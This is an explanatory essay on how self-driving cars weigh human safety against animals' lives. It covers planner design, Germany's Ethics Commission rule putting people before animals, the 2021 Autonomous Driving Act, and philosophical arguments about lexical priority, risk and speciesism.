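# Rules and experience in the ethics of self-driving cars: must humans always come before animals?

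## How a self-driving car comes to weigh a person's safety against an animal's life

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Some companies now run such cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had covered more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

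Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, counts 256,000 crashes with wildlife in the United States in 2000, compared with 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists, and expects even flawless automated cars to keep encountering wildlife. Often the car can slow down, but sometimes the movement that would spare the animal puts a passenger, a cyclist alongside or the driver behind in some danger. The software then needs a way to weigh that danger against the animal's life. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that a few deadly incidents involving pets had prompted Waymo to publish a fuller account of how its cars make decisions.

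### From sensor readings to a path

Engineers commonly build the driving software in four parts. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) lists them as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates where those things will go next, planning picks a path, and control turns that path into steering and braking.

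Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and Waymo (2019) listed animals among the things its cars scan for. The software turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The class is a guess with a confidence score. A low shape at the kerb at dusk might come out as 70% dog, 25% small child and 5% blowing rubbish. Shah and colleagues point out that most prediction software makes no use of this uncertainty, so it would ignore the 25% chance of a child. They compared two nearly identical predictors, only one of which could use the class probabilities along with each object's position. In one simulated scene, the planner that relied on the predictor with class probabilities kept smoothly to its lane, while the planner that relied on the other swerved hard to avoid collisions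 that its predictor had badly estimated.

A self-driving car has to predict the movements of road users who may do one of several things. *Predicting the Future*, Cui's explanation of the method used at the robotaxi developer Motional, gives the example of a vehicle nearing a junction where it may go straight on or turn right. A model that has to predict a single path will often average the two, giving a path between the road ahead and the road to the right. Motional's model therefore predicts several paths for each road user, with a probability for each path and a zone of uncertainty around every point on it. It would likewise allow for a dog on the verge staying where it is, trotting beside the road or bolting across it, and would update the probability of each as the dog moved.

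The planner, the part of the software that compares possible paths and picks one, then takes over. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out a typical sequence:

1. The planner generates many candidate paths from the car's present position and estimates the risk that each would impose on everyone nearby.
2. It sorts the paths by whether they respect certain limits, among them a maximum acceptable risk.
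3. It gives each path in the best available group a cost, a single number that rises with danger, delay and discomfort.
4. It picks the cheapest path, drives a fraction of a second of it, and starts again.

The software rejects any path that breaks a limit, however fast or comfortable, as long as another path stays within the limits. It weighs costs against each other, so it may accept a little more danger to save a lot of time, depending on the weights the designers chose. Much of the argument about people and animals is about whether the software should treat a person's safety as a limit or as a cost.

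Some developers combine the four parts in an "end-to-end" system, in which one learned model turns sensor data into driving commands. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) contrasts this with the modular design. Waymo also trains its main model as a whole, but the model still produces an explicit list of objects, predictions about other road users and proposed paths, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings its own risks.

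Whatever the car's design, there is uncertainty at every stage. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, imagines a car deciding whether to change lanes. It is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% confident that its blind spot is clear. If the 70% applies only when she is there, the chance of a pedestrian in the road is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, compared with a 2% chance that there is already a vehicle in the next lane. These are the chances of an encounter, and injury is less likely because she may jump back and the other driver may brake.

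A planner thus chooses among risks and hardly ever among certain outcomes. More caution would not change this. By Goodall's figures, a passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry eight, and nobody can predict everything that other road users will do in that time. A car could avoid all risk only by staying parked. Most of the choices are routine, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how closely to follow the car in front, but they still affect who bears how much danger.

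### Harm, severity and expected harm

A harm is an injury or a death, and its severity is how bad it is on some scale. Its probability is how likely it is to happen. A risk is the two taken together: a 1% chance of a broken leg, say. To compare risks of different kinds, analysts multiply:

expected harm = probability × severity

Goodall calls this product "risk", as do Geisslinger and colleagues. A separate name, "expected harm", is useful because very different risks can have the same product. If a death counts as 100 and a bruise as 1, a 1% chance of killing someone and the certainty of bruising someone both have an expected harm of 1, but many people would not call them equally bad.

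Goodall uses an example from a patent awarded to Google. A self-driving car is stuck behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and the software considers moving left for a better view. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so the expected harm is 1. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a severity of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, so the expected harm is 2. The less severe event weighs twice as much because it is ten times as likely. Losing the camera's current view, with a severity of 10 and a probability of 10%, comes to 1, the same as hitting the pedestrian. Goodall stresses that the numbers are only illustrations. Sensors and crash records can supply rough probabilities, but somebody has to make the ethical judgment that hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle and ten thousand times as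 bad as losing a camera view.

The patent's table includes no animals. Geisslinger and colleagues likewise define zero, the lowest value on their harm scale, as a collision in which no human is harmed, so a crash that kills a dog but injures no person scores zero.

### When sparing an animal endangers people

Braking is the obvious response to a dog in the road, and often the right one. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) quotes an engineer at Google's X project as saying of such dilemmas that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Davnall explains that if an obstacle is already within the car's stopping distance, any swerve that misses it has to be sharp for the speed, and a sharp swerve can make the car lose its grip on the road. A car sliding out of control through a crowded street is more dangerous than one that hits something while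 slowing in a straight line. She concludes that a self-driving car should brake and stay on course when an obstacle is that close.

She says her argument covers only cases with one vehicle. If a truck is close behind, an emergency stop to save the dog may cause the truck to crash into the back of the car. Hard braking is also risky on a wet road. If the animal is a squirrel, driving straight on may be safest for everyone in the car, since neither a violent swerve nor an emergency stop is worth the danger to them. Hitting a deer or a cow can injure the people inside, so the car protects its passengers by avoiding the animal. But steering away can also be dangerous, because there may be a ditch or a tree on one side and the oncoming lane on the other.

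The interests of people and animals sometimes coincide and sometimes conflict, usually because protecting the animal adds a small danger to somebody. Goodall's 2014 chapter reports that Google's engineers had already asked themselves what the car should do if a cat, a deer or a child ran into the road. A rule that the car should avoid the child no matter what, and the cat if it is safe to do so, depends on how much risk counts as safe. Braking lightly with a car forty metres behind carries some risk, and so does drifting half a metre towards an empty oncoming lane. If a manoeuvre is safe only when it adds no risk at all, the rule gives the cat almost no protection.

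### A dog or a 5% risk

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) asked what an algorithm should do when it can save a dog from almost certain death only by accepting a 5% chance that a person gets hurt. They raised the question in passing, to show why it might help to give different lives different values when the probabilities are far apart, and did not answer it. Their experiment did not test it either, because participants had to steer a virtual car into one of two obstacles, so one of them was certain to be hit.

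Calculating expected harm only partly answers the question. The expected harm to the person is 0.05 times the severity of the injury. The expected harm to the dog is nearly 1 times the severity of a dog's death, which has no agreed number. The question also doesn't specify how severe the injury would be or who would suffer it, and the right answer may depend on both. The injury could be a bruise or a broken spine, and the person could be a passenger, who chose to travel by car, or a pedestrian, who had no part in that choice.

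A human driver would settle all this in about a second. Sütfeld and colleagues observe that we make allowances for people who had little time and information, but that these allowances do not carry over to software whose makers decided its behaviour long before. The makers also decide for every car at once, so they must consider totals that no single driver faces. If a fleet met the dog-or-5% case a thousand times, a policy of always sparing the dog would save nearly a thousand dogs and injure about fifty people who would have been unhurt under a policy of never sparing it.

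This choice resembles the trolley problem, the best-known thought experiment in this area. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's version, a trolley's brakes fail and its driver can either carry on and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think it is permissible to steer, but wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Since the numbers are the same, philosophers have long compared the two cases to find out what matters besides the number of deaths. Writers on self-driving cars replaced the trolley with a car and the workmen with pedestrians and passengers.

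*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) lists the standard conditions for a trolley case, including that the car knows what each action will bring about. The dog question doesn't meet that condition, since the person comes to no harm nineteen times out of twenty. Trolley cases also usually set people against people, whose lives most ethical codes treat as equal, whereas this one sets a person against a dog, whose species nearly everyone ranks lower. If both outcomes were certain, few people would hesitate to let the dog die, so the difficulty comes entirely from the odds.

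Keeling thinks that we can at least learn what to value from cases where the outcomes are certain, and then use a separate theory of decision to handle the probabilities. Davnall replies that the two questions can't be separated so neatly. She borrows the example of a city planning a sports stadium. Nobody would trade a builder's life for an afternoon of football, but cities build stadiums knowing that construction sometimes kills, and they argue about how much to spend on safety. Her reply has force for the dog question, because almost everyone accepts that a person matters more than a dog, but a planner can't determine from that alone whether a 5% risk is too much.

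### Deciding by rule and deciding by experience

One approach is rule-based ethics, which fixes a principle in advance and applies it whatever the details of the case. The German rule that people always come before animals is an example. Goodall's 2014 chapter describes the usual objection that applying rules takes common sense, while computers follow them literally. A car that must obey every traffic law will wait behind a fallen branch until someone clears it, whereas a sensible driver would check for traffic and cross the center line.

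The alternative is experience-based ethics, which means deciding by judgement formed from past cases. The term has three easily confused meanings, which differ in whose experience is used.

A self-driving car may weigh a person's safety against an animal's life the way a human driver does. An experienced driver slows for a dog when no car is close behind and keeps going when one is, perhaps without ever having put this policy into words. Goodall remarks in his 2016 paper that a driver who swerves to avoid a jaywalker accepts a small risk to protect a stranger, perhaps by instinct alone.

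Researchers can also collect many people's choices and fit a statistical model to them. Sütfeld and colleagues did this with a value-of-life model, which gives each kind of obstacle one number and predicts which of two obstacles people will spare. The choices need not be made in real traffic, or by drivers. An American military project that Goodall describes had a panel of experts rate test cases, then adjusted the weights in its software until the results matched the panel's. Anyone can inspect the values in such a model, but they reflect only the kinds of choice used to fit it. If nobody in the study faced a 5% risk, the model provides no evidence of how people treat one.

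A driving system trained on recorded driving learns from how vehicles actually moved. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, and that its cars' own driverless miles now far exceed them. The software also practises in simulation, where it receives rewards and penalties for its actions. Such a system can learn how much room to give a cyclist from a vast number of examples. The recordings must contain far fewer choices between a dog's life and a person's safety, and whatever the system learns from them is spread across the model's internal weights, so no line of code states how much a dog is worth. Waymo still applies rules to this learned driving, using a separate layer to check every proposed path against hard physical constraints and traffic laws.

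## The rule that people always come before animals

The best-known version of the rule is in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report from Germany's transport ministry, then known as BMVI. The minister had appointed the commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge at the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other members came mostly from philosophy, law, engineering and the car industry, and included a bishop, the president of the German automobile club and a senior manager each from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission first met in September 2016 and published twenty rules in June 2017.

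Most of the rules have nothing to do with animals. Rule 2 allows automated cars on the road only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, and Rule 5 requires designs that prevent critical situations. Rule 7 applies when that fails and some harm is unavoidable.

The rule has two sentences. Under the first, "the protection of human life enjoys top priority" in any balancing of legally protected interests. The second requires programmers, within the limits of what is technically feasible, to make the system "accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if doing so can prevent personal injury.

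Rule 7 puts animals and property side by side, but a short chapter on animal welfare separates them. The Commission argues there that people intuitively treat highly developed animals differently from things, and that these animals can suffer, which gives humans a duty to protect them from harm. German law points the same way. Courts can apply the rules on property to animals, but the constitution and the Civil Code give animals a status of their own, and the Animal Welfare Act contains a principle of sparing them pain and suffering. The result is an order with three steps:

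1. Preventing injury to people comes before the interests of animals.
2. If personal injury "can be ruled out", protecting highly developed animals comes before simple, calculable damage to property.
3. Simple, calculable damage to property comes last.

The rule gives people what philosophers call lexical priority over animals, meaning that no amount of a lower good outweighs any amount of a higher one. A car may not injure one person to spare any number of dogs. It may scrape a parked car to save a dog, provided nobody gets hurt, though injury is hard to rule out when harm is only probable.

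The Commission doesn't define "highly developed". Dogs and horses surely qualify, but it is unclear whether hedgehogs or pigeons do, and an animal that doesn't qualify apparently ranks no higher than property. The rule also covers only "calculable" property damage, so protecting a dog does not automatically take priority over preventing damage whose consequences nobody can estimate.

### From human life to a bruise

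The first sentence of Rule 7 is about protecting human life, and the second is about preventing personal injury. The Commission joins them with "thus", as if the second followed from the first, but a personal injury can be as minor as a bruised shoulder, which does not threaten anyone's life. Taken literally, the rule requires the car to kill a dog if braking hard enough to save it would bruise a passenger against the seat belt.

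The rule covers even bruises, though the Commission may not have had them in mind. A lawyer might argue that the second sentence only applies the first, and so perhaps covers only injuries that could kill, but other passages in the BMVI report count against this reading. When the Commission discusses how to limit the number of victims, it would have software accept property damage before injury, and injury before death, so it clearly treats injury as separate from death and less severe. The chapter on animals also gives priority to preventing personal injury without mentioning severity.

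The Commission calls the protection of human life a "summum bonum", a highest good, and infers that damage to property is always preferable to personal injury. The supreme value of life is a reason to prevent deaths and injuries that might be fatal, but it doesn't show that every minor injury to a person matters more than anything that can happen to an animal.

The best defence of the wider rule is probably that a car can't tell in advance which injuries will be minor. A passenger jolted by an emergency stop may have a bad neck, and a cyclist who wobbles may fall under a lorry. The rule would then cover all "personal injury" as a precaution against deaths. This defence is reasonable when the outcome is very uncertain, but much weaker for moderate braking with everyone belted in, where the chance of a death is tiny. It also makes humans' priority over animals depend on how well the software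 can estimate severity, and a strict ranking is supposed to hold regardless of such estimates.

### The tanker and the power grid

The Commission published its doubts about Rule 7. Putting people before property is not always safe as a general norm, because damage to property could go on to injure people, for example if a road tanker spills its oil or a large city's power grid goes down. The Commission accepts that software can't consistently minimise injuries unless it also estimates the consequences of property damage. It concedes that nobody can "normalize" all situations, meaning settle them all by a general norm.

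The same difficulty arises with animals, although the Commission doesn't discuss it. A collision with a cow can injure the people in the car. A car that hits a guide dog may leave a blind pedestrian without a guide in the middle of the road. Software that classifies both collisions as "damage to animals" doesn't account for the danger to people. A sensible programmer would count that danger as a risk of personal injury, but would then have to predict consequences, which a simple ranking was meant to make unnecessary.

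The Commission adopted the rule anyway because it preferred a technically feasible solution, with the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases, over one that the technology of the day did not allow. This is a sensible reason to adopt a rule of thumb, but it supports a much weaker claim than the "unconditional priority" that the Commission gives human life in the next passage. If engineers adopt a rule because it works in most cases, they can revise it when they find a better one.

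Some of the technology now exists in planners that estimate risk, such as the one by Geisslinger and colleagues. Such a planner would not predict a blackout, so the grid example still stands. But the danger of braking for a dog with a car forty metres behind is much closer to what these planners already calculate, so the Commission's practical reason for ignoring the details is now much weaker in such cases.

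### What software may not decide

Rule 8 covers choices between one human life and another. The Commission holds that these choices depend on the particular situation and on unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Software must not replace the decision of "a responsible driver with the moral capacity to make correct judgements". A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully in Germany but is not necessarily culpable, because a court can consider the special circumstances afterwards. Programmers cannot readily turn such a verdict into an instruction written in advance. The Commission suggests that an independent public agency study accidents and process the lessons.

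The BMVI report gives an example of what worried the members. A car on a hillside road comes upon several children playing. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing the children, and would decide on the spot whether to accept the risk of dying. In a highly automated car, the programmer has already decided. Even if most people would call the decision correct, somebody else made it, without whatever a driver would have grasped intuitively about the scene.

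This comes close to a defence of experience-based ethics, at least for human drivers, so it is odd that the Commission doesn't extend it to animals. Whether to brake for a dog also depends on the situation, including the state of the road and the traffic behind. The Commission evidently thought these details could never change the answer, because a person always outranks an animal. That is true when the choice is between a person's death and a dog's, but when the person faces only a slight risk, the right decision depends mostly on the details.

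Rule 8 also leaves a gap in practice. When nobody is at the wheel, there is no responsible driver to make the decision, and the car's software will do something in every situation whether or not anyone has standardised the choice.

Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Its last sentence, which bears more directly on animals, forbids those who take part in creating traffic risks from sacrificing those who don't. Rule 7 treats an injury to a passenger and an injury to a pedestrian alike, but Rule 9 suggests that swerving towards someone on the pavement to save a dog would be worse than jolting the passenger.

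Rule 18 permits self-learning systems only if they make driving safer, meet the safety requirements for vehicle control and do not undermine the other rules. The Commission distinguishes learning systems, which developers train before release, from self-learning systems, which keep changing while the car is in use. In 2017 it considered self-learning too uncertain for safety-critical functions and suggested limiting it to tasks such as adapting to a driver's personal style.

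A model trained on recorded driving and then frozen is a learning system in this sense, so Rule 18 does not directly cover it. Rule 7 still does, because it governs how the system behaves, regardless of how its makers built it. If the recorded drivers often braked hard for dogs when other cars were close behind, a model that copied them faithfully would break Rule 7, and its makers might not notice. The Commission accepts experience-based software only as long as its results agree with the rules.

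### What the German statute requires

Germany put part of this into law with the Autonomous Driving Act, which took effect on 28 July 2021. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021) summarises it. The act covers cars that drive themselves within approved areas, under a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre from outside. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* says the Commission's report paved the way for the act, but calls the act's treatment of dilemmas "(non-)regulation".

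The relevant clause is section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design aims to avoid and reduce damage.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of how important each interest is, and the protection of human life has the highest priority.
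- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the transport committee made small grammatical changes to the surrounding paragraph but did not change these conditions.

The clause is narrower than Rule 7. It mentions neither animals nor personal injury, and gives top priority only to human life. In a choice between a passenger's bruise and a dog's death, it requires the system to consider the importance of the interests on each side. Preventing the bruise may well take priority, because the constitution protects bodily integrity as well as life. The government's explanatory memorandum cites both rights, along with human dignity and Rule 7, so a court could use it to interpret the clause as keeping the Commission's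 order of priority. But the clause requires the interests to be weighed, so the answer could depend on how bad the injury is.

According to the memorandum, the government chose a general rule to guide programmers because a list of individual dilemmas would always have gaps. Another condition in the Bundestag bill is stricter about people. If the technical supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger road users or bystanders, the car must not carry it out and must put itself into a safe state. A supervisor could not, for example, steer a car round an injured deer if that would endanger an oncoming cyclist.

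The ordinance that implements the act does not require the risk to people to be zero. In the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, the federal justice ministry, an authority may approve an operating area only if the cars will not significantly endanger life and limb beyond the general risk of ordinary local traffic. The authority thus compares the risk of the whole service with a normal level of risk.

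*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, describes the law as of May 2026. Sections 1d to 1l, added in 2021, still govern self-driving cars. It also lists the ordinance of 2022, a 2025 ordinance on driving cars by remote control, and a new bill that simplifies the terms for less automated cars. It reports no change to the order of priority. The Bundestag passed the new bill with amendments on 26 March 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). The government's draft, published in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), has mostly administrative aims, such as digital vehicle papers and parking checks.

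### The case for a fixed rule

The argument with the deepest roots in German law starts from human dignity:

1. Every person has a dignity that nobody may trade against other goods.
2. Animals deserve protection because they can suffer, but they do not have this status.
3. Software that injures a person in order to spare an animal uses that person for the sake of something with a lower status.
4. Designers must therefore never write such software, however many animals it would save.

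The Commission takes the first premise from the constitution. It cites a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would reduce the people sacrificed to mere instruments. If the state may not sacrifice a person to save other people, it presumably may not do so to save an animal.

The weak point is the third premise, which extends a claim about sacrificing someone to exposing someone to a risk. The Commission itself insists on the difference. It thinks that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could respect dignity if this lowers the risk to every road user equally and nobody knows beforehand who will be hurt. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few unknown people but is still in everyone's interest. It also accepts the residual risks of automated driving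 in return for mobility, and writes that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". If small risks for the sake of convenience are compatible with dignity, it is hard to see why the same risks for the sake of an animal's life would not be.

A defender of the rule can answer that the comparison with vaccination works only because those who bear the risk also gain safety from it, whereas nobody becomes safer when a car spares a dog. This is a fair point, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to expose people to the risk. But a passenger on a pleasure trip also gains only something she values, not safety, and many people value not killing dogs. Human dignity seems to mean that a car may not drive at someone to save an animal, but it doesn't settle whether the car may brake a little harder than is perfectly safe.

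Predictability is a more practical reason for the rule, because engineers, regulators and other road users need to know beforehand how the car will behave. A fixed ranking always returns the same order, and an inspector can test for it, whereas a judgement made afresh in each case may surprise everyone. But the ranking is only as reliable as the information it receives. If the software switches between "dog" and "small child" for the shape at the kerb, the car's behaviour may change too. Software that followed a published number, such as one treating a person's injury as equal to a thousand dogs' deaths, would also be predictable, because that principle is fixed in advance just as Rule 7 is. Predictability is therefore a reason for having some rule, but not specifically for having one without exceptions.

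Accountability matters more than it did with human drivers. Under Rule 10, responsibility moves from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the legal and policy decisions. The Commission compares collision avoidance with airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates when it shouldn't is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise the risk. A company that followed a strict rule can point to it in court, but one that let its software expose a pedestrian to a risk to save a dog would have to explain why, and could hardly claim to have done everything to protect people.

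That is an advantage for manufacturers, but a rule that is easy to defend in court isn't necessarily a good one. A company could cite Rule 7 in its defence after its car had hit a guide dog and left the dog's owner in traffic. Accountability in the fuller sense requires someone to give reasons and correct mistakes. If the weights that software gives to people and animals were published, anyone could criticize the trade-off, and the agency proposed in Rule 8 could revise the weights after accidents. A strict ranking may hide the same trade-off, because engineers still have to choose how hard the car brakes for an animal. The argument for a strict ranking does work well against learned systems whose makers cannot reconstruct why the car swerved.

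Supporters also appeal to public trust. People may refuse to ride in, or share the road with, a car that could hurt them for an animal's sake. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, that refusal leads to more deaths. A promise to put people first is easy to explain, and the German ministry led its August 2017 announcement with it. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the priority would be protecting people rather than property or animals. But the public may not want the promise in its strictest form. Someone who agrees that people matter more than dogs might still be appalled by a car that hits a dog at full speed because braking carried a tiny risk. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out what people actually choose, and public approval wouldn't by itself make the rule right.

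The last worry is that weighing animals case by case requires a value for each kind of animal, and the people or data that supply the values are biased towards some kinds. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on animals and self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots. Dogs, cats and other domestic animals accounted for 19 of the 33 mentions of animal types that it counted. If the training data lean the same way, a learned system may protect pets better than wildlife for no good reason. A categorical rule also keeps people out of the calculation. This guards against a more serious danger, that engineers who already have software for valuing lives may be tempted to value a child above a pensioner.

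Bias between humans is a serious danger, but Rule 9 already addresses it, and a designer can give a dog's life some weight while still treating all humans alike. Rule 7 also leaves room for bias between animals, because the Commission protects only "highly developed" animals from being treated like property, and someone has to decide which animals qualify. Critics see the ranking of humans above animals as the largest bias of all.

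### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word well known in *Animal Liberation* (1975), and he and Yip Fai Tse have since argued that the ethics of AI should include animals. Tran and colleagues connect this debate with self-driving cars. They cite Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that speciesist patterns prevail in the datasets behind many AI models, and they describe debates about how such bias may reinforce human-centred assumptions. They also searched the proceedings of AutomotiveUI, a research conference on vehicle interfaces, and found only papers that mention animals briefly or discuss giving machines human traits.

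Singer argues that any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that similar interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. On this view, a pain of a given strength is equally bad in a dog and in a human, and species alone is no better a reason for discounting it than race or sex. Rule 7, however, gives avoiding any injury to a person priority over avoiding any harm to animals, and the only difference it mentions is that one victim is human.

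The Commission cannot easily reject the starting point, because it says itself that sentience makes animals worthy of protection. It adds that animals cannot have the same status as humans, but gives no argument for this in the chapter on animal welfare.

Equal consideration still allows a person's life to be worth more than a dog's. Singer accepts that killing a being with plans and hopes for its future usually does more harm than killing one without them, so he could agree with the Commission that a car should hit a dog rather than kill a pedestrian. He objects to the rule when it ranks a person's bruise that heals in a week above an animal's violent death. Critics of the rule need only this narrower claim, which is much easier to accept than full equality between species.

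A common reply is that humans have a special status because they can reason about what they ought to do and take responsibility for it. The BMVI report appeals to an idea of this kind, moral self-determination, which it traces to Kant. But newborn babies and some people with severe dementia cannot reason in this way. If status depended on each individual's abilities, these people would lose some of their protection. Rule 9 expressly forbids distinctions by mental constitution, so the Commission cannot consistently base the priority of humans on an ability that some humans lack.

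In the 1980s, the philosopher Carl Cohen tried to close this gap by tying moral status to the kind of being an individual is. A baby belongs to a kind whose members normally become moral agents, and a dog doesn't. This protects all humans equally, as Rule 9 requires. Critics ask why an ability that an individual lacks should matter just because others of its kind have it. Cohen's defenders can reply that the alternative is to rank human beings by their abilities, which is a strong consideration in favor of his view when the rule is a public one about traffic. Officials have good reason to protect all humans without assessing anyone's mental abilities.

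Bernard Williams, another philosopher, rejected the comparison with racism. He thought that a preference for fellow humans needs no neutral justification, because humans can only make moral judgements from a human point of view. Many people find this convincing, which may explain why the Commission felt no need to argue for the ranking. Loyalty to one's own kind has limits, though. Parents may save their own child before a stranger's, but hardly anyone thinks they may let a stranger's child die to spare their own a grazed knee.

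The priority of humans over animals withstands these objections when a human could die or be seriously injured, and even Singer's principle usually supports it in such cases. None of the replies justifies extending that priority to every human injury, however slight.

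## What a strict ranking implies when harm is only probable

A rule that people come before animals must be made more exact before software can follow it, because the software compares probabilities. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) works out an exact rule of this kind for an official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for autonomous vehicles. A higher limit would please passengers but might kill more pedestrians, and the official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death. She therefore chooses the option with the best expected result for public safety, and considers passenger satisfaction only if the options tie on safety.

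Lee-Stronach wasn't writing about animals, but his rule carries over directly. Let H be the expected harm to people from a manoeuvre, and A the expected harm to animals. Under strict priority, manoeuvre 1 is better than manoeuvre 2 if:

- H₁ < H₂, or
- H₁ = H₂ and A₁ < A₂.

Other ways of giving people absolute priority fail when every option carries some risk. A ban on any manoeuvre that might hurt someone would rule out every option. Philosophers have also tried treating a death as infinitely bad, but infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor with three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a one in a hundred million chance of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously give the safest, but infinite weights make all three equally bad. The two-part rule avoids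 this because H is finite, so a 20% risk counts as worse than a 1% risk.

### A dog in the road and a car behind

The following example uses invented figures. A dog has run into the road in front of a self-driving car. Another car is close behind, a cyclist is alongside, and the planner can choose from three manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of killing the dog | Chance of injuring a person | Dogs killed in 10,000 encounters | People injured in 10,000 encounters |
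|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 95% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 1 |
| Hard braking | 30% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 10 |
| Swerving | 5% | 5% | 500 | 500 |

If an injury would be equally severe in each case, the expected harm to people depends only on its probability. Strict priority then requires gentle braking, and the dog almost certainly dies.

Hardly anyone would defend the swerve, which injures as many people as it kills dogs. Hard braking is easier to defend. Over 10,000 encounters, it would save 6,500 dogs that gentle braking would kill, but it would injure nine more people. Reasonable people could still prefer gentle braking, especially if the injuries were severe.

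Strict priority would give the same verdict with fewer than nine injuries. Suppose the car behind is further back, so hard braking carries a risk of only 0.0101%. That is one additional injury in a million encounters, while gentle braking would kill 650,000 more dogs. The rule still requires gentle braking, and would do so even if the injury were a bruise or there were ten dogs in the road instead of one.

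### Why animals would never count

The example suggests a general argument against strict priority:

1. Under strict priority, harm to animals matters only when two manoeuvres carry exactly the same expected harm to people.
2. Two manoeuvres almost never do.
3. So harm to animals almost never affects what the car does.
4. A car should sometimes brake hard for a dog, even if this adds a very small risk to a person.
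5. So strict priority is the wrong rule.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Expected harm to people depends on speed, distance, the road surface and everyone's likely movements, so two paths that differ in any of these will usually differ in H, if only very slightly. An empty robotaxi on a deserted road might be an exception, since no manoeuvre would endanger anyone. Even there, the software may allow for a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

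Animals would still benefit whenever the safest course for people happened to spare them. A car that avoids a cow to protect its passengers also saves the cow, but it would avoid a boulder of the same weight for the same reason.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, found the same pattern in charitable giving. Some philosophers think that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is worse than losing any quantity of lesser goods. Paying to train one more artist always has some chance of producing a masterpiece. Someone who holds this view and tolerates no risk of missing a masterpiece should therefore give everything to art and nothing to people whose lives are barely worth living. The lesser goods then never affect a decision, even though they have some value on this view.

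Anyone who accepts the fourth premise has already rejected strict priority, and the earlier steps only show how often the two conflict. The premise is a moral judgement that the other premises don't prove. But it is a modest one, since it doesn't require accepting a person's broken leg, or even a 5% risk of one, to save a dog's life.

### Risks that cars already take for speed

Another argument, from consistency, relies less on anyone's feelings about dogs. A car is more dangerous to pedestrians at 50 km/h than at 30, and more dangerous at 30 than at 10. If the official in Lee-Stronach's example held to her principle, she would not only refuse to raise the speed limit but also keep lowering it for as long as this prevented any expected deaths, until cars barely moved, though no country sets its speed limits this way.

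The philosopher Alastair Norcross used speed limits in the late 1990s to attack the idea that one life outweighs any number of mild headaches. A much lower national speed limit would prevent many deaths, but few people think governments must impose one, and the main reason against it is convenience. Norcross, who was writing about benefits to people, concluded that enough small benefits can outweigh a death.

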